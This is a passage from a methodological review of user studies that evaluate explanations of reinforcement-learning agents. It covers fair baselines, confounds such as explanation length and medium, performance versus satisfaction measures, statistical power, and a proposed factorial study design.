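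| Published method | Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, driving | Causal sentences or three older rules | People prefer the causal sentences to those from these rules |
| Published method | Gajcin and Dusparic, dragon grid | RACCER or GANterfactual-RL | RACCER is better than an image-based method on a small grid |
| Published method | Zhang and colleagues, MicroRTS | Causal graph, or SHAP values with earlier states | The graph is more useful than that combination |
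| Variant | Narayanan and colleagues, maze | Contrastive or complete tree | Referring to a known policy helps or hinders |
| Variant | Winikoff, pancake robot and drone | Selected or full list of reasons | Selecting reasons by a foil affects trust |
| Variant | Gajcin and Dusparic, car crashes | With or without the alternative action | Stating the alternative action helps |
| Human-written | Khan and colleagues, course advice | Program's or advisors' explanations | How near the program comes to advisors |
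| Human-written | Gyevnar and colleagues, driving | Program's or other participants' explanations | How near the program comes to bystanders |

None of these comparisons can show that a method is the best available. RACCER was compared with a recent baseline, but one suited to images rather than small grids. To identify the strongest baseline, researchers would need results for several methods on the same task with the same agents, but most build their own test. Gyevnar and Towers therefore call for standard benchmarks.

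The only placebic baseline in the table comes from a chess lesson. Many studies of agents ask people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the agent, and an empty explanation might score as well as a good one on such questions. Adding a placebic baseline would take little work. For the delivery robot, "it turned towards the charger because its policy selected that action" would be enough.

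## What must be equal for a comparison to be fair

Even with a strong baseline, a study can't show that one format is better if the groups also differ in something else. In the StarCraft study, for example, only the causal group read about the agent's goal. Groups can also differ in the agent they watch, in the length, medium and fidelity of their explanations, in their training, in how freely they can ask questions, and in how much of the answer the explanation reveals.

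### The same agent and the same facts

Both groups should see the same agent in the same states. Otherwise, one group may do better because its examples were more revealing. Suppose one group sees the delivery robot at the depot with 4 and then 5 units of battery, while the other sees it with 2 and then 10. The first group can work out exactly where the robot changes its route, while the second only knows that it does so somewhere between 2 and 10 units.

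A single clip can also change opinions. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people a one-minute video of a simulated car that either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both videos, but people who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the agent than those who saw it crash. The two groups' prediction scores did not differ significantly. Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates controlled the examples well, because its three demonstrations differed only in the board on which the old and new policies played.

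The explanations should also contain the same information about the agent's goals and the consequences of its actions. Otherwise, researchers may credit the format for an effect caused by the extra facts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of explaining which tasks a team of agents would do and when, for example in search and rescue. People made better predictions with the new method, which the paper attributes to the new explanations covering both certain and uncertain features. The baseline could leave out dependencies between the agents' tasks, so its readers had less information. Researchers can either list the facts in each explanation and add whatever is missing from the other, or include a third group that reads only the extra facts.

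### Length in words and in ideas

Unequal length can distort a result in either direction. According to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), making explanations longer added about 10 seconds to people's response times, while introducing new concepts added about 20. So two explanations with the same number of words can still differ in difficulty.

A longer explanation may get higher ratings. *Explainable agency* (2024) describes earlier research in which an explanation's length helped predict its quality ratings. It also describes a study in which Lim and Oppenheimer found that people were more satisfied with more complex explanations, especially when the event was complex. The causal sentence in Nashed and Goldman's driving example was the longer one, which may have helped it in a ranking but could have hurt it in a timed test.

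### One policy in four forms

Tambwekar and Gombolay designed their experiment mainly to isolate the effect of the medium. They presented one decision tree, which controlled a car on a three-lane highway, in four forms: a diagram of the tree, a paragraph generated from it, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, and a short program of if-else statements. Each participant saw one form, and all four described the policy completely and correctly.

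Participants watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they picked the car's next few actions from five options and rated their confidence. They then made the same four predictions again with an explanation. The score combines accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ (±confidence after) − Σ (±confidence before)

Each answer's score is the confidence in it, from 0.2 to 1, counted as positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. Someone who answers a question wrongly with a confidence of 0.4 and then correctly with 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 points on that question.

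With an explanation, people who saw the diagram got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people who read the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than people who read the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the diagram (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly. The less computer science experience people had, the better the simplified text did relative to the diagram and the program.

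The medium alone changed scores by more than a quarter of the test. In StarCraft, the causal explanations raised scores by about one correct prediction in eight. If researchers compared a causal diagram with a feature-based paragraph, the medium could account for the whole difference. Madumal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both the causal group and the relevant-variable group a sentence and a graph. The medium may matter less when people have to remember an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants seem to have had theirs in front of them, and following three branches of a diagram is easier than searching a paragraph.

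People may also overlook one medium more easily than another. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) gave 38 people the same messages from a cooking-game partner as text, as speech or not at all. Scores did not differ significantly, but several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, and nobody in the speech group reported this.

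### Questions and training

People can learn more from an explanation if they can ask about it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested this with a credit-scoring model rather than an agent. In one part of the study, everyone saw charts of how much each feature had contributed to an applicant's score. One group also had to ask a chatbot at least ten questions. The chatbot pointed out what the charts couldn't show and, where possible, offered another explanation that could.

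If only one of two formats came with a chatbot, researchers could easily mistake the chatbot's effect for an effect of the format. People who had used the chatbot answered 76% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49% for people without it, although nobody could use it during the test. (The paper's separate results for two kinds of question imply 72% and 44%, which is about the same gain.) The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study as a whole.

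In the StarCraft study, participants chose their own questions, so two people in the same group could read different explanations. Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of questions and the score in the causal group (p = 0.33). But with 30 people, the test had less than an 80% chance of detecting a correlation weaker than about 0.5, and it didn't include which questions people asked. It would help to pair participants across groups and show the second person the other format's answers to the questions the first person chose.

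Training matters because participants can mistake an unfamiliar format for a bad one. Most people need practice to read a chart of expected rewards, but not to read a sentence. Towers and colleagues introduced each of their four formats with a summary and a comprehension question, but several participants were still confused. The researchers write that they would spend more time on the descriptions if they repeated the survey.

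It would be fairer to train people until they can read their assigned explanation format equally well than to give every group the same training time, which may not be enough. For example, training could continue until each person gets nine out of ten practice questions right. But if more people fail the practice with one format and have to leave the study, the people who remain in that group may be more capable on average.

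### Fidelity and answers given away

If only one of two explanations is true of the agent, the difference in results may have little to do with their format. RACCER's advantage over GANterfactual-RL, whose counterfactual states were often wrong, may be an example. Other baselines have had more obvious faults. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their claims on people, many of which only tested whether something was explainable or compared it with a clearly worse baseline, such as one with grammatical or logical errors.

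Researchers can check every explanation against the agent beforehand and use only the correct ones. Their result then holds for correct explanations, and a method that often produces wrong ones may do worse in practice.

The test also shouldn't ask for something that one format states outright. Gyevnar and Towers point out that action prediction doesn't suit explanations that name the next action, and that goal identification doesn't suit those that describe the whole goal. A less obvious case is Xuan and colleagues' test, where the correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the chatbot had taught people about exactly these limits of the explanation. Correct answers rose from 29% to 66% on those questions, but only from 68% to 80% on the rest.

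Testing people on new situations is better. After reading why the robot went to the charger with 3 units of battery and 5 steps to go, an observer could be asked to predict its route with 4 units and 4 steps to go. The robot would take the direct route, but that answer isn't in the explanation.

### When the difference is the merit

Making explanations equal in length and content can remove what makes a format good. Contrastive explanations are meant to be short, and causal ones often include consequences. If researchers pad the contrastive explanations and cut consequences from the causal ones, they may compare explanations that nobody would use. A developer choosing a format wants to know which one works best unaltered.

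Researchers can answer the developer's question and also find out why a format works by using a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. Suppose four groups predict the delivery robot's actions, with these invented results:

| Explanation | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 66% |
| Contrastive | 62% | 70% |

If contrastive explanations are normally short and complete ones long, the developer would compare 70% with 60% and see a 10-point advantage for contrastive explanations. On average, short explanations beat long ones by 7 points, and contrastive explanations beat complete ones by 3. Most of the advantage therefore comes from brevity, and a shorter complete explanation would provide much of it. The effect of length can also depend on the type of explanation. Here, shortening adds 8 points for contrastive explanations and 6 for complete ones.

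Researchers can also treat added information as an experimental factor. In the StarCraft study, they could have given causal chains to two groups and relevant-variable sentences to two others, then told one group in each pair the agent's goal. Septon and colleagues used a similar design when they combined reward bars with two ways of choosing scenes.

In their maze study, Narayanan and colleagues tested every explanation format at every size, but they used different policies for each combination of sizes, so differences between small and large trees may partly reflect the policies. Some combinations may also be impossible, because a complicated policy may have no complete explanation that is both short and accurate.

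### Opinions and performance

A well-matched comparison can still mislead if it measures only opinions. Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings of confidence or understanding can't show whether an explanation helps people do anything. The ratings may also depend on the wording of the questions and on who answers them, which makes results harder to reproduce. They want researchers to decide what an explanation is for and who will use it, and then measure what those people can do. They suggest several tests, each with its own weaknesses:

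| Test | What people do | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Say what the agent will do next | One action may reveal little about a long task |
| Goal identification | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal prediction | Say what the agent will try to achieve next | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual test | Say what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
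| Joint task | Work with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Response time | Answer while a timer runs | Times vary for many other reasons |

In the master's thesis *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, Pierson found that trust is a poor substitute for such tests. 232 people saw video summaries of two agents playing Ms. Pacman, explanations built from data about the agents' play, or both, and answered questions about the agents. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but people's trust in their assessments did not directly correlate with their performance. Pierson concludes that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness separately. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues also covered the subject in a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL* (2024).

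Satisfaction has a similar problem. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) followed up their chess study with a task about the best age to claim a US state pension. They divided 189 people equally among no explanations, placebic explanations and useful ones. In the test, people given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years in the placebic group (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 years in the group without explanations (p = 0.073).

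This time, the researchers also tested whether satisfaction was equal, treating differences of up to half a point on a seven-point scale as negligible. Satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by about 0.05 points between the placebic and useful explanations. The 90% interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so it just fits within the margin (p = 0.048). The researchers could show neither a difference nor equality in how well people thought the assistant explained things.

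People who rated the practice section higher did tend to make smaller errors (r = −0.39). But they gave these ratings after seeing their errors on the test, and one question was whether the practice had prepared them well, so the correlation may only mean that people knew how well they had done.

Ratings are still worth collecting because, as Gyevnar and Towers note, they can help show whether people would adopt an explanation and whether their confidence matches their ability. Someone who dislikes Tambwekar and Gombolay's tree diagram might never use it, however well it works. Objective tests can mislead too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) argues that artificial tasks make people pay attention to an AI system and its explanations, which they may not do when they have a real decision to make. Action prediction is such a task.

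### How large was the StarCraft effect?

The causal group in the StarCraft study scored 1.97 points more than the relevant-variable group, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 3.83. To compare this with other studies, we need to express it in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. We can recover the standard deviation s from the interval, which extends 1.87 points on either side of the estimate. Madumal and colleagues used Tukey's method, which adjusts for comparing every pair of groups. With n people in each group, it gives

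half-width = q × s / √n

For four groups of 30, q is about 3.69, so

s = 1.87 × √30 / 3.69 ≈ 2.8

effect size d = 1.97 / 2.8 ≈ 0.7

If we mistook the interval for an ordinary one, we would get a standard deviation of 3.6 and an effect of only 0.54.

An effect of 0.7 is fairly large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the causal group would outscore a random member of the other group about 69% of the time. But the estimate is imprecise, because the published interval corresponds to effects from 0.04 to 1.4.

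### How many people does a study need?

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and a significance threshold of 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An exact calculation gives slightly larger numbers:

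| True effect d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

A study with 30 people per group therefore has 80% power only for effects of about 0.74 or more. Few studies of agents have had groups large enough to detect small effects. For comparison, the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which is on a different subject, planned for at least 130 people per group to detect an effect of 0.35. Fernandes and Sardinha had 14 people in the text group and 10 in the speech group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 or more. They acknowledge that their study was too small to reliably detect effects of the size they observed.

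These numbers are for a single comparison. With Tukey's adjustment for six comparisons, the StarCraft study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 standard deviations, and an observed difference had to reach about 0.67 to be significant. If the true effect had been 0.4, the study would have detected it only about 15% of the time, and when it did, it would have overestimated the effect. The published effect of 0.7 is only just above the 0.67 minimum, so a larger study might well find a smaller effect.

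Asking each person more questions only partly makes up for having few people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If N people give m answers each and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the answers are worth about

N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a group of 30, eight predictions each make 240 answers, but with ρ = 0.2 they are worth only 100. Xuan and colleagues took this into account with a mixed-effects model, which allows for some people being better at the test and some questions being harder.

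### Correcting for many comparisons

Four groups make six pairs. If the explanations have no effect and researchers test each pair with a threshold of 0.05, they have about a 20% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Tukey's method keeps this chance at 5% across all six pairs. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which Nashed and Goldman used for their 21 tests, would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. The comparison between the causal and relevant-variable groups would have an uncorrected p-value of about 0.007, so it would be significant under this correction too.

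Researchers also need to account for the number of outcomes they measure. Comparing six pairs of groups on four ratings takes 24 tests, and one of them may easily be significant by chance. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing one or two main comparisons and publishing the choice before they collect data.

### A design with eight explanations

The delivery robot can illustrate a study that separates causal selection, contrast and content. Every explanation would have the form "The robot went to the charger … because …". In the contrastive versions, the first gap contains "rather than taking the direct route". In the others, it contains "at this point in its trip", which has the same number of words. The second gap contains one of four reasons:

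| How the method selects the reason | Current state | Future |
|---|---|---|
| By its causal effect on the choice | its battery has 3 units left | it will recharge the battery there |
| By a simpler rule | its parcel is an ordinary one | it will lose a point immediately |

For the current state, the simpler rule is Elizalde's, which picks the feature with the largest effect on the state's value. For the future, the simpler rule picks the next event that is certain to happen, even though the robot would lose a point on either route. This makes eight explanations of 19 words each.

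A ninth group would read a placebic explanation of the same length, ending in "because its policy selected that particular action", and a tenth would read no explanation. All ten groups would watch the same clips of the same robot. The nine groups with explanations would read them as plain text after the same training, and nobody could ask questions.

Fidelity can't be completely equal, because the simpler rules sometimes select something that didn't cause the action, and this is part of what the study tests. But every stated fact should be true, and the researchers should check how often each rule selects a real cause. That check would need many situations, including some in which the two ways of selecting reasons disagree.

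Participants would then take two tests, with no explanations shown during either. In the first, they would predict the robot's route for new combinations of battery level and distance. In the second, they would choose its goal from a list of options such as delivering parcels, staying charged and keeping trips short. None of the explanations names the goal or describes the new situations. The researchers would learn how often people choose the right goal without help from the group that never saw an explanation. They should also ask participants about satisfaction, and later repeat the study with a robot that has a less obvious goal.

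With 64 people per group, the study would need 640 people, about as many as Buçinca and colleagues had in their study of exercise advice. Each main comparison would use all eight explanation groups, for example 256 people with a contrast and 256 without. Three factors and two tests make six main comparisons. Even with a Bonferroni correction, the study would have 80% power to detect effects of about 0.31 standard deviations. Interactions are harder to detect. A single planned test of whether a contrast helps more with causal reasons than with others would have 80% power only if the two benefits differed by about half a standard deviation.

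If reasons about the future helped people and causal selection made no difference, the StarCraft result would look more like an effect of knowing what an action leads to. If causal selection helped with both kinds of content, the case for causal models would be much stronger. A contrast might also help only when the reason after "because" is a real cause. A study with just one causal group and one contrastive group could not detect this.
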